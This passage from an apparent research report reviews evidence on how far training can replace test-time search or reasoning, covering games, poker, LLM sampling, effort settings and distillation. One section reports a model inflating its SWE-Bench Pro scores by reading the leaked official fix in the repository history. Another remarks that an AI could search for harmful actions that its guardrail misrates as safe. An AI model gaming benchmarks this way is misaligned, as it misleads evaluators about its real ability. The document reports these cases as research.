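Of all the evidence from games, Jones's experiment best supports the claim that training reduces the compute needed per query. At a fixed standard of play, more training reduced the search needed, down to a single forward pass. But the problem was small, and training to perfect play on the 9×9 board took just under three hours on one consumer graphics card. Jones measured the rate at which training replaces search only on that board, so the experiment doesn't show whether ten times the training would still replace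 15 times the search in a harder game. The sevenfold growth is a separate result about training for perfect play with search fixed at 64 nodes.

### Go and chess without looking ahead

After its 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero played a tournament against earlier Go programs, with five seconds of thinking time per move, and reached a rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. This was slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015, and about 700 points below the one that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

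The weights were the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from search. The comparison doesn't show how much more training the network would have needed to play as well without search.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how far training alone could go in chess. The training data came from Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, which examines huge numbers of continuations. The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate for a given position and move.

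They ran a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, and also tested the players on 10,000 chess puzzles:

| Player | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | no | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | no | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1,992 | 82.0% |
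| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | no | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer earned a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It was still 412 points weaker than its teacher, so it would be expected to score about 9 percent of the points in games between them. Increasing the network from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling it from there added 40. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further scaling would close the gap or a different kind of network would be needed.

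Playing "without search" here still takes about 30 forward passes in a typical position, one for each legal move. The program also used Stockfish to some extent at the end of games. Training counted every forced win as 100 percent, so the network's ratings did not distinguish quick wins from slow ones, and it sometimes played aimlessly in winning positions. When the network rated all of its five best moves above 99 percent, the program checked this against Stockfish's evaluation and, if the two agreed, played Stockfish's choice.

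Removing the search did not make the program efficient either. Ruoss and colleagues call their models "impractical in terms of speed" and expect they would do badly in tournaments that limit compute. Strong engines use networks designed for fast evaluation and run them on many positions. The experiment shows that a network can learn most of a search program's skill, but not that this takes less compute than search.

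Later chess networks come closer to the claim that a trained network needs little computation per query. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela team, describes networks that Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge play better than their own at a similar size and with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies another Leela network, BT4, which outputs probabilities for all moves in a single pass. The paper rates its play without search at grandmaster level. In the paper's own match, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2,100, but this is a weak test because that rating is well below grandmaster level.

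AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point gap therefore describes one network from 2017 and doesn't establish a limit on what a single pass can do. Still, the top chess engines continue to use search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17, which combines search with a fast network, as the strongest engine.

### Two readings of the same results

In the chess table, Leela's value network without search came within 52 rating points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations and solved slightly more puzzles. A better network had replaced nearly all of the older program's search. The network was better for several reasons, including its design, so the improvement can't all be attributed to more training. But when Leela also ran 400 simulations, its rating rose by 440 points, so search was still needed for the strongest play.

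Both conclusions are right because they concern different goals. Better training keeps reducing the search needed to reach a fixed standard of play. But if the goal is to play as well as possible, search is worthwhile as long as it improves on the network's move. In 9×9 Hex, search stops helping once the network plays perfectly. Chess and Go programs have not reached that point.

For a Scientist AI, the comparison at a fixed standard is usually the relevant one, because its answers must be accurate enough to act on but needn't be better than a rival's. A guardrail may be an exception. If the AI it monitors can search for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, the guardrail must meet a higher standard as that search gets stronger.

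### Poker: search compared with a larger model

Poker adds hidden information. A player has to estimate what cards the opponent holds, which brings the game closer to inference. The main evidence comes from Noam Brown, who built poker programs with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University.

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to work through in advance. Poker programs therefore used to solve a simplified game beforehand, sorting similar hands into "buckets" and computing a single strategy for each bucket. The resulting strategy, called a blueprint, becomes larger and more detailed with more buckets. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) measured the effect of also computing during play. In their experiments, the program waited until certain shared cards had been dealt, then computed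 a finer strategy for the rest of the hand.

Exploitability measures how much worse a strategy does than perfect play against an opponent who knows the strategy and makes the best possible response. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, and lower is better. The table gives the exploitability of the method's strongest general version in three reduced forms of poker.

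| Game | Buckets | Blueprint alone | With solving during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In both flop games, solving during play with 200 buckets did about as well as a blueprint with 150 times as many. The contrast was greater in turn hold'em, where a hundred times more buckets cut exploitability in half, while solving during play cut it to a sixth.

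In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) uses this comparison to argue that poker researchers had misdirected their effort. Teams in the annual computer poker competition kept building larger models. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands. Its successor Libratus, which solved subgames during play, beat four professionals two years later.

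The factor of 150 compares the sizes of blueprints, not amounts of compute, and leaves out the compute used for solving, so it is not an exchange rate like the one in Hex. Using more buckets and solving during play worked best together. In large flop hold'em, adding buckets reduced exploitability from 49.1 to 8.8 even when the program solved during play.

Comparing programs from different years doesn't give an exchange rate between training and test-time compute either. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* reports that training Libratus took 3 million processor-core hours, worth about $100,000, and that playing took 1,200 cores. Better algorithms had reduced both kinds of compute by 2019, when Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker after less than $150 of training, and it ran on 28 cores during play.

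Solving during play can also make a program much easier to exploit. The simplest method assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far and uses this to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, in effect starting from a posterior. The method usually did well in these experiments, but in large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets it raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8. An opponent who knows the method can depart from the blueprint, and the program then solves the game using the wrong probabilities. Similarly, Potash found that averaging over poorly judged statements made the answers of DeepSeek's model worse.

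A later program, ReBeL, makes these beliefs explicit. Brown gives the example of a player who holds one of 13 possible cards and bets with any card except a three. Before the bet, each card has probability 1/13. After the bet, Bayes' rule gives the three probability zero and every other card 1/12. ReBeL's network takes the full set of probabilities as input and estimates how good the situation is for each player.

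So even here, the program computes the posterior exactly, and the network amortizes only the search that follows. This is possible because a player in Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that these methods break down in the board game Stratego, where a player's 40 hidden pieces could be in close to 40 factorial arrangements, or about 10^48. A Scientist AI would have to handle even more possibilities. The poker results show that search is valuable under uncertainty, but they are weak evidence that a network can learn the posterior.

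### Hard and rare positions

Training can replace search in Hex and in grandmaster-level chess, even when the network is limited to a single forward pass. The results are weaker on hard and unfamiliar positions.

The largest of Ruoss's transformers failed on 4.6 percent of chess puzzles, about 23 times the 0.2 percent failure rate of its teacher, Stockfish. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move in the sequence is right, and without search the network has to pick each move from its immediate evaluation.

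In Go, a ladder is a sequence of forced moves that can run across the entire board. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn, because anyone can follow them one move at a time. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in its training, after many subtler ideas.

How often a position comes up also affects learning. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that AlphaZero agents improve on common positions before rare ones, even though the common positions are harder to model. Larger networks played worse than smaller ones in some games where, unusually, end-game positions are among the most frequent. The larger networks seem to have learned the end-game better but lost some accuracy on the opening, which mattered more. Hülskamp and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their prior-data fitted networks.

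Ruoss's networks handled new positions well. Only 14.7 percent of the positions in the main test set also appeared in the training data, so the networks can't have relied on memory. But the new positions were of a familiar kind, taken from the same website one month later, so they tell us little about how a network would handle positions unlike any that people reach in ordinary games. Search has an advantage there because the rules apply equally in every position. It can follow an unusual line of play to its end and record who won, even if the network's initial evaluation was poor.

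### What is special about games

Games are easier than the problems a Scientist AI would face, mainly because their rules are known exactly. AlphaGo Zero's search always computes the correct position after a move. A Scientist AI has to learn its theories from data, so a longer computation could correctly derive the consequences of a wrong theory.

Self-play can also generate unlimited practice data, given enough compute, and the positions it produces are much like those the program will encounter later. Bengio's design can generate unlimited examples too, but they come from the system's own theories, so they may not resemble the questions it receives from the outside world.

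Finally, every game ends with a result that does not depend on the network's ratings. If the network rates a losing position as winning, it will lose games from there, and training will correct the rating. For most latent statements, such as "the witness told the truth", training has no such result to use.

Even with all three advantages, self-play works reliably only in a narrow class of games. Brown explains in the Latent Space interview that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play converges to a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. That guarantee doesn't hold outside this class, and he expects the same kind of self-play to produce "really weird behavior" in an area like mathematics.

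The search methods do not transfer easily either. In the interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (Imbue, 2023), Brown called those used in poker and Go "relatively domain specific" and said that how to use extra computation in language models was still a big open question. Language models have since used extra computation in a much more general way, by writing out long chains of reasoning.

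## Sampling, search and longer reasoning in language models

A language model that answers a question with a single word uses about one forward pass, as AlphaGo Zero did for each move when it played without search. To spend more compute on the question, one can sample many answers and choose among them, search over partial solutions, or let the model write a long chain of thought before it answers.

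### How models use extra computation

Repeated sampling works because a language model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities its network outputs, so a second run on the same question can produce a different answer. Majority voting selects the most frequent answer. Best-of-*n* selection uses a verifier to score all *n* answers and selects the one with the highest score. The verifier can be a program, such as a set of tests for code, or another trained network.

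Search applies the verifier to unfinished solutions. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, used a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a mathematical argument between 0 and 1. In beam search, the program keeps several unfinished solutions, extends each by one step and drops those with the lowest average scores. In lookahead search, it writes a short continuation after each possible next step, scores the continuations, keeps the best next step and repeats from there. This resembles AlphaZero's tree search, except that a language model has no game rules that determine which steps are valid.

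A model that uses a chain of thought needs no second program while it is in use. It writes out intermediate work and can go back to correct a mistake. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, one of the first such reasoning models. R1 attempted problems in mathematics and programming, and a program checked its final answers. Reinforcement learning then made outputs that earned a reward more likely. R1 learned to backtrack and correct itself even though the reward did not depend on the intermediate text.

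A model can generate several samples in parallel, but it has to generate the tokens in a chain of thought one after another, so a long chain makes the user wait (lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R, 2026).

### Coverage and the problem of choosing

Coverage, also called pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right. If each sample is right with probability *p*, coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If it solves the problem 0.01 percent of the time, 100 samples give 1 percent coverage and 10,000 give 63 percent.

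Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) increased the number of samples by four orders of magnitude and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. *Test-Time Compute Scaling* summarises the growth as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in samples added about the same amount of coverage. On any single problem, the chance that at least one sample is correct rises from almost zero to almost certain within about two orders of magnitude. Coverage across the whole set grows steadily because the problems vary in difficulty, and each tenfold increase brings a harder group within reach. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250.

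Coverage is useful only if there is a way to recognise the right answer. For code, tests do this. Elsewhere the system has to choose among its samples, and its accuracy at choosing improves much more slowly than coverage as samples are added. Majority voting raised the score of Minerva, a mathematical language model from Google, from 33.6 to 50.3 percent on a set of competition problems, according to the Stanford slides, but the gains from voting level off before 100 samples. A vote can only find the model's most probable answer. If the right answer comes up 20 percent of the time and one wrong answer 30 percent, a vote over a thousand samples will almost certainly pick a wrong answer, even though about 200 of the samples are right.

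A trained verifier can do better than a vote, but it also makes mistakes. In the experiments by Bilal and colleagues, the verifier's score for a solution was the average over its steps. A ten-step proof with nine perfect steps and one fatal error can average 0.9 and beat a correct proof whose steps each score 0.85. The method still helped a lot on moderately hard problems. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, with ten runs per problem and the model choosing the search method for each. Its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 43.8 to 65.4 percent. On the 30 harder problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for secondary school students, it solved three instead of one. The gains were also weaker on the hardest problems in the 500-problem set, where the verifier's scores were less reliable.

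### When extra samples stop helping

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied selection in a model simple enough to solve on paper. A "teacher" generates data from a linear formula plus random noise. A student fits the data by Bayesian linear regression, which gives an exact posterior, and answers a new question by drawing *k* predictions at random. A judge with a linear formula of its own picks the prediction closest to what that formula gives. The judge's formula may differ from the teacher's. (In the full version the judge also chooses with some randomness.)

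With a perfect judge and many samples, the squared error falls as 1/*k*². Twice as many draws leave the nearest one about half as far from the truth, and half the distance is a quarter of the squared error. Suppose the draws follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, centred a distance Δ from the truth. For large *k*, the calculation gives

mean squared error ≈ π *s*² exp(Δ²/*s*²) / *k*²

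The exponential makes selection very inefficient when the student's predictions are far from the truth. If they centre three standard deviations away, the student needs about 90 times as many draws to reach the same error as one whose predictions centre on the truth. Only training can move the centre. Halder and Pehlevan likewise find that the advantage of extra samples over extra training shrinks as the task gets harder.

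With a poor judge, drawing more samples can increase the error. Suppose the truth is 0, the student's draws centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge picks the draw closest to −1. A single draw has an expected squared error of 2. With five draws, the error falls to about 0.5 because the two biases partly cancel. With thousands, the chosen draw is almost exactly −1, and the error rises back to about 1. Halder and Pehlevan saw the same pattern when small language models answered school mathematics questions and another model judged the answers. Accuracy fell beyond a certain number of samples.

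In this model, extra samples help more than extra training when the judge is good and the student already has plenty of data. At that point, more data can no longer reduce the error of a single draw, because each draw reproduces the noise in the student's data, but selecting among draws can still remove that noise. Some of this advantage is artificial, because a student that output the centre of its posterior instead of a random draw would have no such noise to remove.

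### Small models against larger ones

Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) tested whether test-time compute could make up for a smaller network. They had a small model use this compute either to search with guidance from a process reward model or to revise its own answers repeatedly. They chose the method based on their estimate of how hard each mathematics problem was for the model. With total compute held equal, the small model matched or beat one about 14 times larger on easier problems, but the larger model did better on the hardest ones.

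This may be because, by the formula for coverage, a hundred samples can raise a small chance of success at most a hundredfold. They raise a 1 percent chance to 63 percent, but a one-in-a-million chance only to about one in ten thousand, which is still too low to be useful. A larger or better-trained network can start with a much higher chance of success.

That work used a model that predates reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) repeated the comparison using public benchmark results for newer models. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens. Models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300, about one fourteenth as many. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but its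 token counts imply 14.) Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated a factor between 10 and 100.

The factor of 14 is close to the 15 that Jones measured in Hex, but Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens and Jones counted arithmetic operations. A token usually takes more operations in a model with more training compute, because the network tends to be larger, so the saving in compute is smaller than fourteenfold. The language models also came out at different times and differ in other ways besides training compute.

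Two models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, was trained with nine times the compute of gpt-oss-20b, although it uses only about 40 percent more parameters for each token. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more per token. Training therefore partly replaced reasoning and partly made it more productive, so on hard tasks a better-trained model benefits more from longer reasoning.

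### Reinforcement learning and the o1 charts

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with two charts. One plotted the model's score on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plotted it against the compute used per question. In both charts, the score rose in a roughly straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each axis covered a hundredfold increase.

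In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared how o1's score rises with test-time compute and with reinforcement learning. A hundred times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The score rises half as steeply with reinforcement learning, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much of it. Ten times as much reinforcement learning lets the model reach the same score with roughly a third as many tokens. OpenAI's later charts fit this estimate, since its next model, o3, had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched it with a third of the tokens.

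The exchange rates measured so far imply very different amounts of training would be needed to eliminate test-time reasoning. The last column assumes that training replaces a chain of 30,000 forward passes with a single pass, and that the exchange rate stays constant throughout.

| What increases tenfold | Measured on | Fall in test-time compute | Training needed for a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
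| AlphaZero training | 9×9 Hex | 15 times | about 6,000 times as much |
| Total training compute | science questions | 14 times (in tokens) | about 8,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | mostly mathematics | 3 times (in tokens) | about a billion times |

Hex is the only setting where anyone has checked the exchange rate between training and test-time compute down to a single pass. The rate probably doesn't hold that far in language models. Villalobos and Atkinson describe the tradeoff as L-shaped, meaning that past a certain point, more training without more test-time compute yields less and less, and vice versa.

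The last row also looks worse than it was in practice, because reinforcement learning started from a tiny base. In Ord's illustration, if it used 1 percent as much compute as the earlier training on text, a tenfold increase raised total training compute by only 9 percent, and the model then needed a third of the tokens on every question. Once the two stages use equal compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Elon Musk's company xAI suggested it had reached equal compute with Grok 4 in July 2025.

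Reinforcement learning can also increase the amount of test-time compute worth spending on a question, whereas amortization would reduce it. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, from which Anthropic probably developed it. At the same number of tokens, the older model was only slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from the newer model's ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer.

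Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. Both points are fair. Laboratories treat training curves as confidential, and Ord's come from one company and one mathematics competition, so they cannot support a precise ratio of 100 to 10,000. There is stronger evidence that more reinforcement learning lets a model reach the same score with fewer tokens, since the comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5 both show it.

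### Effort settings in 2026

Some developers now let users set the tradeoff themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from July 2026, comes in three sizes, each with five or six levels of reasoning effort, so a user can choose the amount of training and the amount of thinking separately. Developers implement effort levels in quite different ways. Qwen3 models stop thinking when they reach a thinking budget. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to adjust its reasoning effort according to a keyword in its instructions. Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling at many effort levels, with a penalty for each token it wrote.

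*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks at all or most of their effort settings, keeping the tasks and instructions the same. The results show how much the models still depend on thinking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond for five of the models.

| Model | AIME, no reasoning | AIME, low | AIME, highest tested | GPQA, no reasoning | GPQA, low | GPQA, highest tested |
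|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 96.7 | 64.0 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 | 72.6 | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 82.4 | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 97.3 | 81.8 | 78.8 | 90.0 |
| Inkling | 25.7 | 77.7 | 94.3 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 87.9 |

The "no reasoning" setting turns off the separate reasoning stage, but a model can still work through the problem in its visible answer. This may be why Claude Sonnet 5 did better with reasoning off than at the low setting. The scores in the "no reasoning" columns are therefore likely to be higher than the models would reach in a single forward pass. Even so, Terra solved fewer than one in ten AIME problems with reasoning off, compared with nine in ten at low effort. Scores fell less on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge.

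Turning off reasoning didn't always save compute either. Agent tasks require the model to take many actions in turn. On those that Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort. The run with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much.

More effort usually raised the overall score, but a model sometimes failed tasks it had solved with less effort. When Sol went from its second-highest to its highest tested setting on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks and failed eight it had solved at the lower setting. Luck alone can produce such reversals. A model with an 80 percent chance of solving a task at either setting will succeed at the lower and fail at the higher 16 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues checked four runs per task on another benchmark and found reversals about as often as chance would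 produce them, so they don't claim that the probability of solving any particular task went down.

Other evidence is harder to explain by luck. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer physical causes from images, which is closer to inferring rain from wet grass than most benchmarks are. On 200 six-step questions, high effort raised the accuracy of the OpenAI model Sol from 59.5 to 74.0 percent and lowered that of a Gemini model from 15.5 to 8.0 percent. The effect on Sol also varied by apparatus. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 100 percent on driven pendulums but fell from 70 to 50 percent on a test of stress in transparent materials, though each had only ten questions. A possible explanation for the declines is that models reasoning for longer use more details of the image but misread them, and then build later steps on the errors.

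Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning at high effort may come from models finding the answer instead of working it out. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, and its original version left the official fix in the project's history. Sol looked at that fix on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at the highest setting tested, while its success rate rose from 61.4 to 77.3 percent. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59.1 percent at both settings, so the measured benefit of test-time compute for Sol came largely from having more time to find the fix. The sample was only 44 tasks, and some other models, such as Kimi K3, still gained from more effort.

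The best policy that Sun and colleagues tried was to start at the lowest effort setting and switch to the highest only if an outside check found the answer wrong. It matched or beat constant high effort on every model and benchmark, and the median saving on GPQA was 41.5 percent. Some of the success comes from having two attempts. In a separate comparison, two attempts at high effort solved even more tasks but used more compute. Li and colleagues used a similar procedure for posteriors, running MCMC only on datasets that failed a check.

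It also shares the weakness of depending on the check. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to choose a setting after reading the task, the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. A posterior network would face this problem for most latent statements, because they have no outside check.

### Thinking for longer than in training

It matters whether a model still benefits from reasoning for longer than it ever did during training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) gives the example of a model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens per problem during reinforcement learning. Its performance might level off at 100,000 tokens even if it writes more, or it might still be improving at a million tokens, or a billion. Tillman calls this continued improvement "compute extrapolation".

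Tillman sets the boundary for extrapolation at an amount of compute *N*, chosen so that 99 percent of training compute went to tasks that each used *N* or less. This keeps a few unusual tasks from determining the boundary. Suppose a training run uses 10^17 operations on every task except one, which gets 10^21. The network will have learned very little from that one task, so if it later improves with 10^21 operations per task, the improvement should still count as extrapolation. Under the 99 percent rule it does, provided the one large task used no more than 1 percent of the run's compute.

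Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The slope is the ratio of the gains beyond *N* to the gains predicted by extending the curve from below *N*. If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points below *N* and four points above it, the slope is 0.4.

Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 stopped improving near their training lengths, and that laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't easily check this, because laboratories don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training, but they can see that the useful amount of test-time compute has grown. Ruiloba Portilla found that on most benchmarks the token budget with the best score generally rose from one half-year to the next, though every generation still showed diminishing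 returns. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the compute limits on AI agents changes both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Both findings fit Tillman's account, but they would also fit a simpler one, in which laboratories trained newer models on longer tasks.

If thinking helps only up to the training length, then training has already run computations as long as any that are useful later. The network has practiced on problems of that size and might amortize them by learning shortcuts, just as AlphaGo Zero learned to propose moves that had once taken 1,600 simulations to find. Under compute extrapolation, the model gets its best answers from computations longer than almost any in training. Training can't have stored the results of these computations, because they hadn't been run yet.

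Training has stored a method. A pupil who learns long multiplication on three-digit numbers can use the same procedure to multiply two thirty-digit numbers. This takes 900 single-digit multiplications instead of nine, and no amount of practice on three-digit numbers lets the pupil skip them. Training still helps, because the extra time would be useless without the method. But each new problem still has to be worked out. Developers can train the next model on the results, which turns some of that work into train-time compute.

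Compute extrapolation therefore improves the accuracy of a system that can reason for a long time, but it weakens the claim that a query takes about one forward pass. The further past its training length a model can usefully reason, the more of its ability depends on computation that a single pass leaves out.

### Fixed tasks and growing demands

According to the Stanford slides, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, OpenAI's model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and today's systems work for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of such growth. Models may be taking on larger tasks, which would also have taken a person longer, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second would mean that a given task now takes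 more thinking, which would be the opposite of amortization.

The evidence suggests that newer models need less reasoning for a fixed task. By Ord's figures, o3 needed about a third of o1's tokens for the same score, and GPT-5 about a third of o3's. If both ratios held on one benchmark, the reasoning tokens needed would have fallen about ninefold in a year. Over roughly the same period, the longest runs went from seconds to hours because people were asking for harder tasks. If a model needs a ninth of the compute for an old task, but its users give it tasks a hundred times as large, it will still use about eleven times as much compute in total.

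Prices have also fallen, but the decline overstates the contribution of training. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a fixed set of benchmarks at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 per year. The estimates range widely, and some of the decline came from better chips and more efficient software, which lower prices without replacing any test-time reasoning with training.

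The amount of thinking a model does also doesn't show how much it needed. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that the highest setting used up to 42 times as many tokens as the lowest. The models did not stop early when a problem was easy. Measured token use is therefore an upper limit on what the task required, and sometimes a very loose one.

More training reduces the test-time compute that language models need for a fixed result. On competition mathematics, they still need more than a single forward pass, and going from no reasoning to a little reasoning often made the largest difference. They came closer to needing only a single pass on science questions. For a system like the Scientist AI, the benefit depends on which questions people ask. If its job is to check the actions of other AI systems, and those systems take on tasks that last for weeks,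 the questions it has to answer will get harder as the tasks do, even as the old questions need less reasoning.

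## Training the results of long computation back into the network

Two language models usually differ in more than their amount of training, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence that training has replaced computation at test time. A more direct test is to let a single model find answers by long computation, train it on those answers, and measure how much of the improvement remains when it answers without the long computation. This technique is called distillation of search. In AlphaZero, for example, the network learns to propose the moves selected by its search.

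### Removing the written steps

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried this at Meta on Llama 2 70B, an open language model. For most tasks they proceeded as follows, without an answer key:

1. The model answers each question by a slow method, such as rewriting the question first or reasoning step by step.
2. It does this several times, and the researchers keep the question only if one answer wins a majority.
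3. They delete the intermediate text and train the model to give the answer straight after the question.

The table gives accuracy in percent. For the judging task, it gives agreement with human judges.

| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
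| Judging which of two replies is better | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

The most impressive success is in judging which of two replies is better. The slow method lists criteria, scores both replies on each one and combines the scores, which takes about 2,100 tokens. After training, the model used four tokens and matched human judgments more often than the slow method had. It probably improved on the slow method because the researchers had removed every training example on which that method's verdict changed when the two replies swapped places.

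More than half of the last-letter gain came from practice at the task rather than from the slow method. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it still reached 69.5 percent.

On school mathematics, training preserved none of the gain. The training set had only 7,461 questions, and just 57 percent of its answers were right, so a bigger and cleaner set might have done better. Yu and colleagues also cite a method that deletes the reasoning steps gradually during training. It does much better than deleting them all at once, but still worse than writing the reasoning out.

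### Reinforcement learning as amortized sampling

Developers have had more success in mathematics with reinforcement learning, which keeps the written steps. If training rewards correct answers, as it did for R1, and also penalises departures from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), the best possible result has a simple formula:

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the base model's probability for solution *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. This is Bayes' rule with the base model as the prior and the exponential in place of the likelihood. Suppose 2 percent of the base model's solutions to a problem are correct, a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and *β* is 0.1. The weight of each correct solution is then multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000, and correct solutions make up 99.8 percent of the total.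 A user sampling from the base model would need about 300 tries and a verifier to be equally sure of finding a correct solution. In this idealised case, training does that sampling and checking in advance.

The formula also implies that if the base model gives a solution zero probability, no reward can raise it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something similar happens in practice by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but with tens or hundreds of samples the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had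 128 tries per problem.

Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's successful solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also already gave a high probability to the solutions that its trained version wrote. In one training run, single-answer accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while coverage with 256 samples fell.

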